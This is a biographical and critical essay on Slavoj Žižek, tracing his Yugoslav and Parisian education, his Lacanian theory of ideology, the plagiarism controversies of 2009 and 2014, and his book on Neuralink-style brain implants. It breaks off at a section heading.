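# Slavoj Žižek: his philosophical career and how he came to write about AI

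## Studies and two doctorates in Ljubljana and Paris, 1967–1989

Slavoj Žižek (born in Ljubljana in 1949) is a Slovenian philosopher who interprets politics, film and technology using the ideas of G. W. F. Hegel, the German idealist of the early nineteenth century, and Jacques Lacan, the French psychoanalyst who reworked Freud with the help of linguistics. Most readers know him for his books on ideology and the jokes and Hollywood plots he uses to explain them. He has also written a book about brain implants (2020) and, since 2023, a series of essays about chatbots. He developed the concepts in these later writings before 1989, in socialist Yugoslavia and in Paris, during which time he never held the university post he had trained for.

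Žižek is the main source on his own early life, and he admits he is not a reliable one. The preface to one of his books describes him giving six public lectures on consecutive Mondays in the winter of 1989–90. When G. Mannes Abbott asked about them for No Subject's *Never Mind the Bollocks*, a profile based on interviews from 1998, Žižek said that the setting was "completely fake" and that he did this sort of thing all the time. University records and colleagues' memories, where they exist, deserve more weight than his anecdotes.

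### The master's thesis and the lost post

Žižek enrolled at the University of Ljubljana in 1967 to study philosophy and sociology. That year he also published the first Slovene translation of a text by Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher who was then founding deconstruction, the practice of reading a text for the points where it undermines its own distinctions. Žižek told Christopher Hanlon in No Subject's *Psychoanalysis and the Post-Political* that most philosophers in Ljubljana belonged to one of two camps. The official camp taught a vague humanist Marxism linked to the Frankfurt School, the German critics of modern culture, while the opposition followed Martin Heidegger. Žižek's first book was on Heidegger and language. He grew suspicious because the two camps had begun to sound alike.

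French structuralism, which explains myths, texts and minds by the relations among signs, gave him a way out of both. "Our professors were completely lost," his fellow student Mladen Dolar recalls in Body Literature's *Breakfast With Zizek* (2015). They took French theory for a passing fashion.

After his first degree, in 1971, Žižek wrote a 400-page master's thesis called "The Theoretical and Practical Relevance of French Structuralism". *Enjoy Your Zizek* (Boynton, 1998) lists its subjects as Lacan, Derrida, Kristeva, Lévi-Strauss and Deleuze. Žižek was an intern in the philosophy department at the time, and everyone expected the department to hire him. Dolar, who witnessed what happened, recalls in SIstory's *The Philosophical Trinity* that the examiners thought the thesis brilliant but disliked its attitude to Marxism. They demanded an appendix to clarify that attitude, put Žižek through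 an "utterly humiliating defense" and barely let him pass, and the job went to someone else.

Dolar and COBISS, the Slovenian research register, both date this to 1975. Abbott's profile has Žižek out of favour from 1973, so either the trouble began well before the defence or someone misremembered the date by two years. The later date fits the politics, as Yugoslavia had liberalised in the 1960s and then tightened control again, with a new constitution in 1974. The authorities usually kept awkward intellectuals away from students rather than jailing them.

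Between his defence in 1975 and a new job in 1977, Žižek translated philosophy from German, wrote, and lived off his parents. He speaks of four or five years without work, but the dates leave room for about two. He also did his military service in this period, in the Croatian town of Karlovac. Some accounts give its length as four years. The 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Slavoj Žižek* gave it as one year, and only that figure fits the dates.

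Former professors with connections got him that job, which was at the Marxist Centre of the League of Communists of Slovenia, the ruling party. According to Dolar, the Centre began as a kind of think tank for watching new ideas in the West and declined into writing up the party's internal committee meetings. Žižek took minutes, helped with the occasional speech, and travelled to philosophy conferences in Italy and France at the Central Committee's expense. He has since enjoyed the irony that he was considered too unreliable to teach but helped write speeches for the party leadership. He took minutes for four years according to an interview with Daly in *Åbningen af et filosofisk rum*, but for two according to Abbott, which fits the start of Žižek's next post.

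In 1979 friends found him a research position at the university's Institute for Sociology. The institute did not let him do philosophy, so he proposed a study of Slovenian national identity and said he first had to clarify the concept of a nation. Nearly twenty years later he told Boynton that he was still clarifying it. He said he wrote his annual reports by changing the verbs in his research proposals from the future tense to the past. He had no students or teaching duties and spent his time writing.

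According to the Faculty of Arts record, Žižek's first doctoral dissertation concerned the possibilities of a "materialist turn" of Hegel within psychoanalytic theory. Božidar Debenjak supervised it, and the faculty conferred the degree on 30 June 1981. Some accounts give the dissertation the structuralism title, which belongs to his master's thesis, and the European Graduate School's *Slavoj Žižek* says it was on German idealism.

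### Paris and Jacques-Alain Miller

Lacan died in 1981, the year Žižek first spent time in Paris. Jacques-Alain Miller, Lacan's son-in-law and editor, took over the teaching. He was good at turning Lacan's three decades of digressive seminars into something like a system. Miller gave a weekly public course, and when he opened *Du symptôme au fantasme, et retour* (1982), he promised at least 28 sessions by the end of June. He also ran a closed seminar of thirty people at the École de la Cause freudienne, which went through Lacan's texts page by page. He admitted Žižek and Dolar to it after a short interview. Dolar says Miller let them in because the Slovenians had been publishing Lacan for years and he had nobody else in Eastern Europe: "we were the last stronghold of Western culture on the eastern front."

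Miller also got Žižek a teaching fellowship and became his analyst. Lacanian analysts end a session when they hear a significant word rather than when the hour is up, and Miller's sessions rarely lasted more than ten minutes. Žižek claims he invented his dreams and symptoms throughout. Abbott reports that the analysis lasted a year, but a biographical note on No Subject's *Talk:Slavoj Zizek:Biography* gives its length as several years.

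In his second dissertation, at the University of Paris VIII, Žižek read Hegel, Marx and the American logician Saul Kripke through Lacan. Its title, *La philosophie entre le symptôme et le fantasme* ("Philosophy between symptom and fantasy"), echoes Miller's course of 1982–83. Žižek has called the dissertation a retranslation of the psychoanalytic reading of Hegel he had already made in Ljubljana, so the two doctorates are closer to one project than their dates suggest. SIstory and the biographical note date the second doctorate to 1985, while COBISS gives 1986. He may have defended it late in 1985 and received the diploma early in 1986, but this is a guess.

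Miller passed the thesis but declined to publish it. Žižek took it to a rival Lacanian faction's press, and French books drawn from it appeared in 1988 and 1990. The disagreement was partly philosophical. Žižek told Abbott that Miller "never fully bought my return to Hegel". Dolar remembers Žižek realising in 1986 or 1987 that nobody in Paris would make his career, and turning to English-language readers.

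### The Ljubljana school

The group he came back to had formed around *Problemi*, a Ljubljana journal that since the mid-1960s had printed almost anyone outside the official line, including modernist poets, nationalists, liberals and Marxists of several kinds. The journal was published openly, and the masthead accompanying *Epistemološka analiza procesa znanstvenega spoznanja pri G. Bachelardu* (1982), an article on a French philosopher of science, lists the Socialist Youth League as publisher. In 1981 the conservative and non-Marxist contributors won permission to start another journal, *Nova revija*, and the Lacanians gradually took over *Problemi*. A book series, Analecta, followed in 1985. The Society for Theoretical Psychoanalysis, with Žižek as its president, coordinated the publishing. Accounts differ on when the society was founded, with dates ranging from the late 1970s to the late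 1980s.

The Ljubljana school is a group of philosophers who combine Lacan's psychoanalysis with German idealism and the critique of ideology. Žižek, Dolar and Rastko Močnik were members from the start. Renata Salecl, Miran Božovič, Zdravko Kobe and Alenka Zupančič, who has since written about ChatGPT, also belonged to it. According to the entry on Zupančič in SIstory's *The Philosophical Trinity*, Dolar taught her in the early 1980s, and Žižek supervised her doctorate on Kant's ethics, which she finished in 1996 and which became the book *Ethics of the Real*.

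The group was playful. Žižek wrote a hostile review of one of his own books on Lacan under a false name. He also published a clumsy attack on a nonexistent book in the journal *Anthropos*, and Boynton reports that customers were asking for the book in shops the next day. None of the group's members treats patients, and in 2015 the Slovenian Society for Lacanian Psychoanalysis objected to the label "school of psychoanalysis" for that reason. The older society replied that it had only ever claimed to do theory.

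Žižek told Hanlon that Lacan's following in Ljubljana was due to "some incredible contingency" and offered only conditions that allowed it. Borders were open, the regime tolerated ideas so long as nobody organised against it, and every main current of Western philosophy was represented in the city. Slovenia also had no psychoanalytic tradition, whereas those in Zagreb and Belgrade may have kept Lacan out. Dolar puts more weight on the professors' hostility and the clampdown of the 1970s, which the group survived by sticking together. Boynton adds a political motive. As Žižek remembers it, the Yugoslav socialist regime preferred cynics who privately thought the system corrupt and stayed at home over sincere believers. A theory of why people go on obeying what they do not believe was obviously useful there. These explanations are compatible, though the split at *Problemi* probably mattered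 as much as any of them, because it left a small group of Lacanians with a journal to fill.

### Six terms from Lacan and a reading of Hegel

The *symbolic order* is Lacan's name for the system of language, rules and roles into which a person is born. A child has a surname and a nationality before it can speak, and neither is a fact about its body. Žižek noticed an example in the lift of a New York hotel, where the buttons skipped from twelve to fourteen. The building still has a thirteenth storey, but people sleep better there because the number is missing. Their experience of the building depends on how its floors are numbered as well as on its physical structure.

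The *big Other* is this same order as people imagine it addressing or judging them. It exists only because they act as if it did. Žižek's favourite illustration is canned laughter. A tired viewer watches a comedy without smiling while the soundtrack plays laughter, and afterwards feels relieved and thinks it was a good evening, without believing that a person in the television laughed on the audience's behalf.

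Žižek uses *subject* to mean the gap left when words fail to capture a person, not a mind or an inner life. Suppose someone writes a page about themselves for a job application, reads it back, and finds that every line is true but the whole somehow isn't them. Žižek denies that the page missed a real self hidden underneath, though that is the natural conclusion. Lacan's symbol for the subject is $, a capital S with a bar through it.

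For Lacan, the *unconscious* is what a speaker's words convey beyond what the speaker means. Freud's example is the chairman who opens a difficult meeting by declaring it closed. The chairman has repressed the wish to be elsewhere, and it returns in the choice of word. Some critics, including James Hurley, complain that such an approach stays inside the psyche and has little to offer against institutions. Žižek replied to Hanlon that "the unconscious is outside, crystallized in institutional practices". People who handle money know that it has no magical value but treat it as though it had, so their belief lies in the buying and selling. This answers half of the complaint, since a critic of institutions learns where to look but not much about what to do there. Judith Butler has raised a related doubt about whether a theory so general can account for particular historical exclusions and losses.

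*Jouissance* is enjoyment that goes beyond pleasure and can be painful or compulsive, as when someone scratches an insect bite until it bleeds and does not want to stop. The *superego* is an inner command to enjoy, rather than the familiar conscience that forbids things. A person on an expensive holiday feels obliged to have a wonderful time, fails, feels guilty and books another excursion, and obeying the command only makes it stronger. Žižek took the idea from Lacan's essay "Kant with Sade", in which "Enjoy!" works much like "Do your duty!"

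These terms also shape his interpretation of Hegel. On the usual reading, alienation ends when people recognise that some power over them is their own product and take it back. Ludwig Feuerbach applied this idea to religion, arguing that human beings had projected their best qualities onto God and should reclaim them. Žižek thinks Feuerbach stopped too early. In the preface to a reissue of *Ils ne savent pas ce qu'ils font* (1990), the book version of part of Žižek's Paris research, Olivier Surel explains that Žižek makes a similar charge against the Frankfurt School, which assumed that a theory of alienated individuals must promise a state without alienation, with every contradiction resolved.

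Žižek does not expect such a state. For him, overcoming alienation means finding that the alien power is itself divided and not complete, as people had believed it to be. In the European Graduate School's metaphysical version of this idea, Hegel's Absolute, the whole of reality, is "constantly at war with itself", and "subject" is the name for the gap in it. The person and the order that rules the person therefore share the same gap.

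A story Žižek told Boynton for another purpose illustrates this. In the late 1970s a Slovenian publisher wanted to bring out an anthology of Soviet dissidents and asked the party for permission. The Central Committee was terrified of committing itself and answered that the publisher was free to decide. The publisher had assumed that someone in the party leadership knew the rules, but nobody did. Learning this does not give the publisher power over the committee, and a more orthodox Marxist would call that the flaw in Žižek's view as a theory of liberation. Žižek answers that an authority known to have no secret knowledge has lost much of its hold, and that a fully transparent society under common control was never possible.

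### *Mladina*, the party and the 1990 election

In the second half of the 1980s he became a public figure at home as a columnist for *Mladina*, a youth weekly that attacked the army and had become the main forum of the opposition. In 1988 the Yugoslav army put a soldier and three journalists, two of them from *Mladina*, on trial over military secrets. Žižek helped form the committee that defended them. Its opponents called it a shadow government about to overthrow the communists, and he later told Abbott that they were right. That October Žižek, who had stayed in the League of Communists throughout the years it kept him from lecturing, left with 32 other intellectuals in protest at the trial.

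Slovenia, still a Yugoslav republic, held its first free elections in 1990. Žižek ran for one of four seats on a collective presidency and came a close fifth. He stood for the Liberal Democrats, a party that had grown out of the Socialist Youth League and opposed both the communists and the nationalist right. *Professor Slavoj Zizek*, Birkbeck's university profile, says that he "nearly won" the presidency, which makes it sound like a contest for head of state. His first book written in English, *The Sublime Object of Ideology*, had come out in 1989.

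## The Sublime Object of Ideology and the international career that followed

In *The Sublime Object of Ideology* (1989), Žižek set out to introduce Lacan, use Lacan's ideas to rescue Hegel, and revise the theory of ideology. The book became famous for its work on ideology, which here means the ideas that make a social order look natural or fair to the people living under it, and so help to keep it going.

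The older view, that ideology is false belief, comes from Marx, who wrote of people exchanging goods that "they do not know it, but they are doing it". For example, a worker may sign an employment contract believing it is a free bargain between equals. Marx held that the worker has nothing to sell but labour, and that the employer keeps the surplus it produces. On this view, the arrangement depends on people misunderstanding it, so a critic who explains the contract properly should end its power over them.

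Žižek's doubts about this drew on the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, whose *Critique of Cynical Reason* (1983) was a bestseller in Germany. Sloterdijk thought that people had largely stopped being naive, and that they saw the interests behind official phrases but carried on anyway. An employee can mock the company's mission statement over lunch and spend the afternoon carrying it out, and proving the statement false won't change what the employee does.

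Žižek argues that the illusion in ideology lies in what people do rather than in what they think, so even cynics are not free of it. He therefore rejects the view that ideology is finished and that only force and self-interest hold societies together. Theodor Adorno of the Frankfurt School had come close to saying this about totalitarian regimes.

### Money, disavowal and fantasy

His main example is money. Žižek calls people "fetishists in practice, not in theory" because they treat money as though it had a magical value they know it lacks. If asked, they would say that a banknote is printed paper that gives its holder a claim on part of what a society produces.

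The term goes back to Marx's commodity fetishism, in which a relation among people looks like a property of a thing. A banknote has value because people accept it. Similarly, a king is a king because others act as his subjects, though they think they obey him because he is king. Žižek adds that people keep acting on this mistake even after they understand it. An economist who can explain why money has value still uses it as if the value were in the banknote itself.

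The book's title comes from a detail Žižek found in the work of the German Marxist Alfred Sohn-Rethel. Coins wear thin, but buyers and sellers treat them as if they were made of a substance that time does not affect, and the issuing authority will replace a worn coin at full value. Žižek calls this imaginary, indestructible body inside the physical one a sublime object.

Psychoanalysts use the term *disavowal* for knowing that something is false while acting as if it were true. Its formula is "I know very well, but still…". The knowledge and the belief can coexist because the knowledge is in a person's head and the belief is in their conduct. Žižek illustrates this with a joke about a man who thinks he is a grain of corn. Doctors cure him and send him home, but he runs back in terror after meeting a hen. He tells them he knows he is not a grain of corn, but asks whether the hen knows it.

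He also draws on Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and religious thinker. Pascal advised people who wanted faith but could not find it to take holy water and have masses said, saying that belief would follow. Žižek takes this to mean that someone going through these motions already believes without knowing it.

One can object that the money example contains no illusion. A shopkeeper takes a banknote because the next person will take it too, which is a sound reason. Žižek could accept this about the shopkeeper, since his claim is about the practice. He argues that everyone acts as if the paper had value in itself, and that it keeps its value only while they do. But then "belief" no longer means something a person holds to be true, and much of the book's argument depends on readers accepting that use of the word.

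Žižek argues that *fantasy* keeps this conduct in place. He means an unconscious scenario that structures reality, not a daydream that offers an escape from it. For example, people who know that a government office is not all-powerful still behave at the counter as if it were.

Žižek explains the idea with a dream that Freud recorded. A father falls asleep in the room next to his dead child's body. A candle tips over onto the body, and the father dreams that the child is standing beside him, asking, "Father, don't you see I'm burning?" On the usual reading, the dream protects the father's sleep until the light and smoke become too strong. Lacan thought the father woke to escape the child's reproach, which was harder to bear than the fire. Žižek compares ideology to this waking because it gives people an orderly social world in which they need not face a conflict that no arrangement can settle.

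If he is right, irony does little to weaken a regime. He already had a local example in Laibach, a Slovenian band formed in 1980 that performed with Nazi symbols and repeated official slogans with a straight face. Most public intellectuals in Slovenia were appalled or looked for a hidden joke. Žižek thought the band did more damage by repeating the slogans in earnest, since the authorities could easily tolerate people who laughed at them. Alenka Zupančič, then a teenager, recalled this to the sociologists Bar-El and Baert for *'The Fool' Revisited* (2021) and said that Laibach now explain themselves in his terms. That is good evidence that he influenced the band, though it hardly shows that the band weakened the state.

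### Ernesto Laclau and the English readers

The French books drawn from Žižek's Paris research had made little impression. *The Sublime Object* appeared with Verso, a left-wing London publisher, in a series run by the political theorists Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, and Laclau wrote the preface. Bar-El and Baert call this "vouching", in which a senior figure lends their reputation to a junior one. Laclau called the Ljubljana school "one of the most innovative and promising theoretical projects" in Europe. He also warned readers that Žižek repeated his argument in one setting after another instead of advancing it step by step.

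The preface also presented the book as post-Marxist. Laclau and Mouffe were post-Marxists, who denied that class struggle has any built-in priority over feminism, ecology or other causes. As Homer points out in *It's the political economy, stupid!*, Laclau recommended the book to readers in "a post-Marxist age" and barely mentioned Marx, although the book's first chapter is about how Marx invented the symptom. Communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe, and a former dissident with a thorough knowledge of American films suited the moment. Žižek also invited the label by praising Laclau and Mouffe in his introduction and calling Hegel the first post-Marxist.

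Žižek then reached a wider audience with two books on popular culture, *Looking Awry* (1991) and *Enjoy Your Symptom!* (1992). Both explain Lacan through Hollywood films and genre fiction, and Homer considers them Žižek's least political works.

Žižek's treatment of *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which people mistake a computer simulation for the real world, is typical. In a lecture in Karlsruhe in October 1999, he said that the Matrix is simply Lacan's big Other. He had watched the film in Slovenia next to a man who kept exclaiming that there was no reality, and he said he preferred him to the intellectuals who looked for philosophy in the plot. The lecture became a journal article and then part of a 2002 book.

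In *Conversation with Slavoj Žižek about Slavoj Žižek* (Parker, 2008), Žižek was asked about his jumps between thinkers. He defended the method, saying that he looks for one small feature that links two fields. His best example comes from *The Sublime Object*. Economists before Marx had traced the value of goods to labour, and Marx asked why labour took the form of a commodity's value. Freud similarly asked why an ordinary thought had taken the form of a dream. The parallel is a real discovery about how the two men reasoned. Žižek's film examples are weaker evidence because he picks films that fit, but they make Lacan readable.

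### Later books and posts

His longer philosophical books return to Hegel and to the idea of the subject. *The Ticklish Subject* (1999) defends the subject of Descartes's "I think" against most contemporary schools of thought. *The Parallax View* (2006) concerns pairs of viewpoints that no third viewpoint can reconcile, such as the mind as someone experiences it and the brain as a scientist describes it. *Less Than Nothing* (2012) interprets Hegel in more than a thousand pages. *Hegel in a Wired Brain* followed in 2020. In *Zero Point* (2025), a book of essays, he asks how to tell a defeat from a disaster and how to face despair without giving in to it.

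Žižek has continued to work in Slovenia while holding positions abroad. He has held research posts at the University of Ljubljana since 1979 and is a senior researcher there. He is also Global Distinguished Professor of German at New York University and teaches philosophy and psychoanalysis at the European Graduate School, a private institution based in Switzerland.

Until mid-September 2025 he was international director of the Birkbeck Institute for the Humanities in London, founded in 2004. Some biographies still list the post as current, including the one in *Conversation with Slavoj Žižek* (2025), the Katholische Akademie in Berlin's announcement for an event on 19 September that year.

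### Films, newspapers and the fool

Astra Taylor's documentary *Žižek!* (2005) followed him on tour and at home. Sophie Fiennes then directed *The Pervert's Guide to Cinema* (2006) and *The Pervert's Guide to Ideology* (2012), in which he explains his ideas through film clips. A third, *The Pervert's Guide to Utopias*, was new when Bleasdale (2026) interviewed him in Italy for *Why Slavoj Žižek probably hates you*.

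After the attacks of September 2001 he also became a regular commentator in newspapers and on television. In 2003 he wrote the text for a catalogue by the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch, reportedly in ten minutes. In April 2019 he debated Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist and self-help author, in Toronto on happiness, capitalism and Marxism. Tickets sold out faster than those for the local ice hockey play-offs, according to *The Rise of the Rockstar Intellectual* (Robinson, 2026).

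The fullest study of this rise is *How Slavoj Became Žižek* by Eliran Bar-El, a sociologist at the University of York. The University of Chicago Press withdrew the first edition, published in 2023, because of missing and wrong citations. The bookseller Adlibris dates the revised edition to May 2025.

Bar-El's explanation relies on what he calls positioning, which is how writers present themselves and how others present them. For instance, Bar-El (2023) describes how Žižek uses the introduction to *The Ticklish Subject* to place himself among a wide range of rival political and intellectual camps. The earlier article with Baert compares Žižek with Jean-Paul Sartre, who won authority by being serious and consistent, whereas Žižek swears, contradicts himself and plays the fool. This appeals to audiences who distrust experts but makes academics take him less seriously, so Bar-El and Baert call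 him a "sacrificial intellectual".

They worked from a large archive of his books, articles and videos, and from long interviews with Žižek, Dolar and Zupančič. All three belong to the same circle, and the account of why audiences liked him would be stronger if it included interviews with audience members. Digital media explain only the later part of his rise, because Laclau's preface and the film books had made Žižek's name before most readers were online. The reviewer for Inside Story, an Australian magazine, suggests a motive from Žižek's own philosophy. If belief lies in what people do, a philosopher who doubts intellectual authority ought to behave as if he has none.

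Žižek is ambivalent about his fame. In Taylor's film he says that making him popular is "a resistance against taking me seriously". By 2017 he was complaining that *Le Monde* mostly ignored him and that *The Guardian* had stopped answering his messages. He now also publishes a newsletter on Substack, where writers can reach subscribers without an editor. When Bleasdale brought up his nickname, "the Borat of philosophy", Žižek told people to look at his "big fat books".

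### Do Lacan and Marx fit together?

Laclau, who had introduced Žižek to English readers, became one of his sharpest critics. In 2000 he wrote that Žižek's thought was "schizophrenically split" between a sophisticated Lacanian analysis and an old-fashioned Marxism that Žižek had not examined closely enough. Their disagreements had grown over the previous decade. In 1990 Žižek had objected that Laclau and Mouffe treated a person as a set of social positions, and so left out the gap that keeps anyone from fitting those positions completely. He later argued that campaigns for the recognition of identities left capitalism untouched.

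Boyle defends Žižek in *The Four Fundamental Concepts of Slavoj Žižek's Psychoanalytic Marxism*, arguing that Lacan supplies an explanation Marxism lacked for why exposing an ideology so often fails. Boyle also quotes Žižek's admission that psychoanalysis cannot "directly substitute for a proper Marxist social analysis".

Given that admission, Žižek needs an economic analysis, but he had trouble providing one. He told Parker in 2003 that he did not know whether he was a Marxist, and wondered whether Marx's theory of value still worked, since applying it strictly might show that the oil-rich Arab countries were exploiting the West. When Parker pressed him on the deadlocks in his writing, he answered that it was "better inconsistent than inconsequential". That is a fair defence of following each idea to its end, but it does not show that the ideas belong together, and Laclau's criticism on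 this point seems largely right.

Homer found a more troubling inconsistency between two versions of an essay Žižek wrote during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. The version published in *New Left Review* rejected both the bombing and the Serbian government. An almost identical draft, already circulating online, lacked the published version's reassuring left-wing conclusion and said that there were "not yet ENOUGH bombs". Homer recognises the phrase as an allusion to Lacan, but most readers would have taken it as a view on the war.

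### Recycled text and the 2014 plagiarism case

Critics complain that Žižek repeats himself, and examples are easy to find. Homer noticed the same joke in three books, and Robinson cites Bar-El's remark that the work has a "copy paste quality". This reuse may help explain how Žižek publishes about two books a year. In September 2014 *The New York Times* printed his essay on the Islamic State, then added a note that several sections had already appeared in his book *Violence* (2008). The blog Critical Theory reported that a reader had spotted the overlap.

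The theologian Adam Kotsko thought the fuss was absurd and mocked the idea that Žižek must "write things fresh every single time". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) disagreed. Kotsko has a point about lectures and books, where a philosopher may reasonably apply an old argument to new material, but a newspaper's editors have more reason to feel misled if they paid for a new essay.

On 9 July 2014 the conservative blogger Steve Sailer remarked that a passage in a 2006 article by Žižek in the journal *Critical Inquiry* was suspiciously clear. The passage summarised a book by Kevin MacDonald, who portrays Jewish intellectual movements as a strategy for advancing Jewish interests. Inside Higher Ed reported that another blogger compared it with a 1999 review by Stanley Hornbeck in *American Renaissance*, a white nationalist magazine, and the two plainly matched. *Critical Inquiry*'s managing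 editor told reporters that Žižek had "absolutely" borrowed from Hornbeck, according to Open Culture's *Slavoj Žižek Charged With Plagiarizing a White Nationalist Magazine Article* (2014). The journal would have made him remove the passages if it had known.

Žižek apologised. In an email quoted in Slate's *Why Did This Famous Marxist Philosopher Plagiarize a White Supremacist Magazine?* (2014), he said that a friend had sent him a summary of MacDonald's book and told him he could use it freely. He had not known that the friend had copied from Hornbeck. He added that the passages merely reported a theory for which he had "no affinity whatsoever", and nothing in the case suggests that he shared MacDonald's views. But by his own account he printed someone else's summary as his own, and the article would have needed an acknowledgement even if the friend had written every word.

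He had been in similar trouble in 2009, when he apologised for attributing to Noam Chomsky a remark about Barack Obama that Chomsky had never made. He told Harper's that he had repeated a false report in the Slovenian media (*Žižek on Chomsky*, 2009). In October 2014, Thomas Basbøll, a writing consultant in Copenhagen, found that *Violence* included a paragraph by the French philosopher Jean-Marie Muller without proper credit. Žižek said that the publisher had changed his manuscript without telling him. When Basbøll asked the publisher about this, it replied that it no longer had the proofs and could neither confirm nor deny Žižek's account (Basbøll, *Answer from Profile Books in re Zizek*, 2014).

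## Hegel in a Wired Brain: brain implants and post-humanity

Žižek was writing about digital technology more than twenty years before his book on brain implants. *The Plague of Fantasies* (1997) has a chapter on cyberspace, a term that then covered both the internet and virtual reality. He thought its imitation of life might be too complete, whereas critics at the time often worried that people would exchange real life for a poor substitute. On his Lacanian view, desire depends on delay and guesswork, so a medium that supplies any image on request can leave its users with nothing to want.

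In his 1999 lecture on *The Matrix*, Žižek asked why the machines in the film keep people at all. They use human bodies in tanks as batteries and have to give each one a simulated life, when almost any other source of energy would be less trouble. He answered that the machines feed on jouissance. He also argued that the hero's awakening in a tank is itself a fantasy, in which people imagine themselves as passive instruments of someone else's enjoyment, and that this fantasy secretly supports their everyday sense of being active and free. He used the argument again in Munich on 22 May 2026, in a lecture he posted on his newsletter as *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Subject*. A hole in a film's plot is weak evidence for a theory of enjoyment, but the earlier point about desire and delay became central to his case against brain implants.

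### Neuralink and the Singularity

Neuralink is an American company that Elon Musk founded with eight others to connect brains to computers. Its implant has fine electrodes that pick up spikes, the electrical signals of neurons. Its software learns which patterns accompany an attempt to move a hand, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move their hand. US regulators cleared human trials in 2023, and Musk announced the first implant on 29 January 2024. The first patient has used it to play video games, browse the internet and post on social media. Musk promised high-volume production and fully automated surgery for 2026.

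Musk hopes implants will do much more. In 2017 he described "consensual telepathy", in which two people would exchange concepts without putting them into words. Žižek calls a brain with such a link a wired brain and the end point the Singularity. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized that word for a future in which human and artificial intelligence merge and the machine part becomes vastly more powerful. The legal philosopher Szymaniec (2025) points out in *The Problem of Transhumanism in the Context of Individual Freedom and Dignity* that Žižek is more interested in a network through which people share thoughts and experiences directly.

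*Hegel in a Wired Brain* came out in 2020, the 250th anniversary of Hegel's birth. Much of the argument had already appeared in *The digital police state* (2019), an essay for an Iranian philosophy journal. *Critical Inquiry* published another version in the summer of 2020, and the *New Statesman* ran an edited extract after Neuralink's first operation.

Hegel is in the title because the Singularity resembles a popular reading of his philosophy, in which mind overcomes its separation from the material world. Žižek thinks this reading is wrong. Hegel's word for overcoming, *Aufhebung*, means cancelling something and preserving it at the same time. In Hegel's account of the family, for example, members give up some of their separateness but remain individuals. Szymaniec observes that a network that dissolved its members into one mind would not preserve them as individuals. Žižek adds that Hegel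 expected people to reconcile themselves to their limits, including having a body and dying, rather than escape them.

### Why Žižek takes the idea seriously

Žižek admits that the science is "dubious, for the time being", but he refuses to dismiss the wired brain. In an essay for The Philosophical Salon, an online magazine, he calls such a dismissal "itself an escape from the threat". His remark concerns sceptics' motives, but people can doubt the technology for good reasons as well as out of anxiety.

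William Benzon, a scholar of literature and cognition, questioned Žižek's account of shared experience in *Has Žižek lost his mind or is he just lost in space?* (2020), published on New Savanna. Žižek had written that even a modest form of shared experience would change everything. Benzon replied that there is nothing modest about sharing experience directly, and asked why anyone should grant that it is possible. He argued that the brain has no port that would mark incoming signals as another person's, and that a neuron has no way to distinguish a pulse from its own brain from one that started in another. Linking millions of neurons might therefore produce confusion rather than the telepathy Musk expects.

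Benzon's point about single neurons leaves open what a whole brain could learn. People with cochlear implants learn to hear speech in pulses from an electrode, although those pulses travel along a nerve that already serves hearing. There is no comparable route into the brain for another person's memories or ideas, and Žižek never explains how engineers might make one.

Žižek considers an objection from some philosophers, who hold that experience depends on a person's body and surroundings as well as on the brain. If they are right, copying what happens in the brain would not copy the experience. He finds this inconclusive because the surroundings have to register in the brain somehow, and amputees can feel a limb that is no longer there.

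Žižek's argument assumes a machine that can record thoughts and feelings, reproduce them in another head, and do this among many people at once. An implant that detects an attempt to move a hand is far from recording thoughts and feelings. Most of the book's philosophy still works if readers treat it as asking what telepathy would do to people, without expecting it soon. The political warnings, however, depend on the technology being developed, and Žižek offers no evidence for his claim that it is "clear" that secret agencies are working hard on brain links.

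### What a brain reader would miss

Musk assumes that thoughts are complete before anyone puts them into words, and that words only simplify them. Žižek disagrees: "I only learn what I wanted to say by effectively saying it." He borrows an example from Hegel about children who first draw in colour and later prefer a grey pencil. Some educators thought school was crushing the children's creativity, but Hegel thought giving up colour helped them express ideas. Žižek's modern example is Hugh Grant's character in *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, who stammers through a declaration of love. The stammer makes him believable, whereas a fluent speech would have sounded like a robot reciting.

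Žižek himself raises the obvious reply to his objection, which is that people think in words, so an implant could record those words along with everything else. He accepts this and bases his objection on the unconscious instead.

Žižek explains the unconscious with a joke from the film *Ninotchka*. A customer orders coffee without cream. The waiter apologises that there is no cream, only milk, and asks whether it can be coffee without milk. The coffee is the same either way, and only what is missing differs. Žižek thinks the unconscious exists in this way, and he doubts that a machine limited to facts about the brain could detect it. Suppose a woman talks fondly about everyone in her family except one brother. A recording would contain all her words, but a listener would notice the omission only by comparing them with what she might have said.

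This does not prove that the machine must fail. If the omission affects how she speaks and behaves, software with years of her conversation might infer it much as an analyst would. Žižek mostly puts the point as a question, and the joke seems to support no more than that.

He is more persuasive when he argues that desire depends on obstacles. In courtly love, the medieval tradition in which a lover endlessly puts off sex, the delay makes the affair erotic. Žižek imagines a device that stimulates the brain's pleasure neurons directly and produces a stronger orgasm than any partner could. He suspects that the user would feel something like Freud's melancholy, having the thing they desired but no longer desiring it. He had the same worry about cyberspace in 1997.

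He generalises this into a claim that humanity's highest achievements depend on failure, mortality and sexuality, so removing these limits would remove the achievements too. Szymaniec considers this the most valuable part of the book. Legal philosophers usually explain human dignity by people's freedom to choose, by the rule against treating them as objects, or by the conditions of a decent life. Žižek does not use the term "human dignity", but Szymaniec reads him as adding imperfection to this list and argues that the law should acknowledge it. It is hard to see how a court would apply this. Neuralink's patients want to be rid of a limitation, and Žižek gives no test for distinguishing paralysis from the limits people need.

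### Consent and steering

Musk responds to fears about privacy by saying that people would have to will a thought to be read, just as they have to will their mouths to talk. Žižek asks how Musk knows this, since the machine would read the activity of neurons, and nobody is aware of their own neurons. "How should I know if I am plugged in or not?" he asks. Žižek thinks people in a shared mind might keep their individuality and feel entirely free, with no idea that someone was steering them, whereas most writers on the subject ask whether people would lose their individuality.

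Taken literally, the question is easy to answer, since people know whether a surgeon has put an implant in their head. But they may not know what the implant is recording at a given moment or who receives the data. Phone users already face this uncertainty about their location data. To steer someone, the device would also have to send signals into the brain. If it could, Benzon's claim about neurons would support Žižek, because a brain that cannot tell foreign pulses from its own would have no obvious way to notice the interference.

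### Beckett and the disappearing subject

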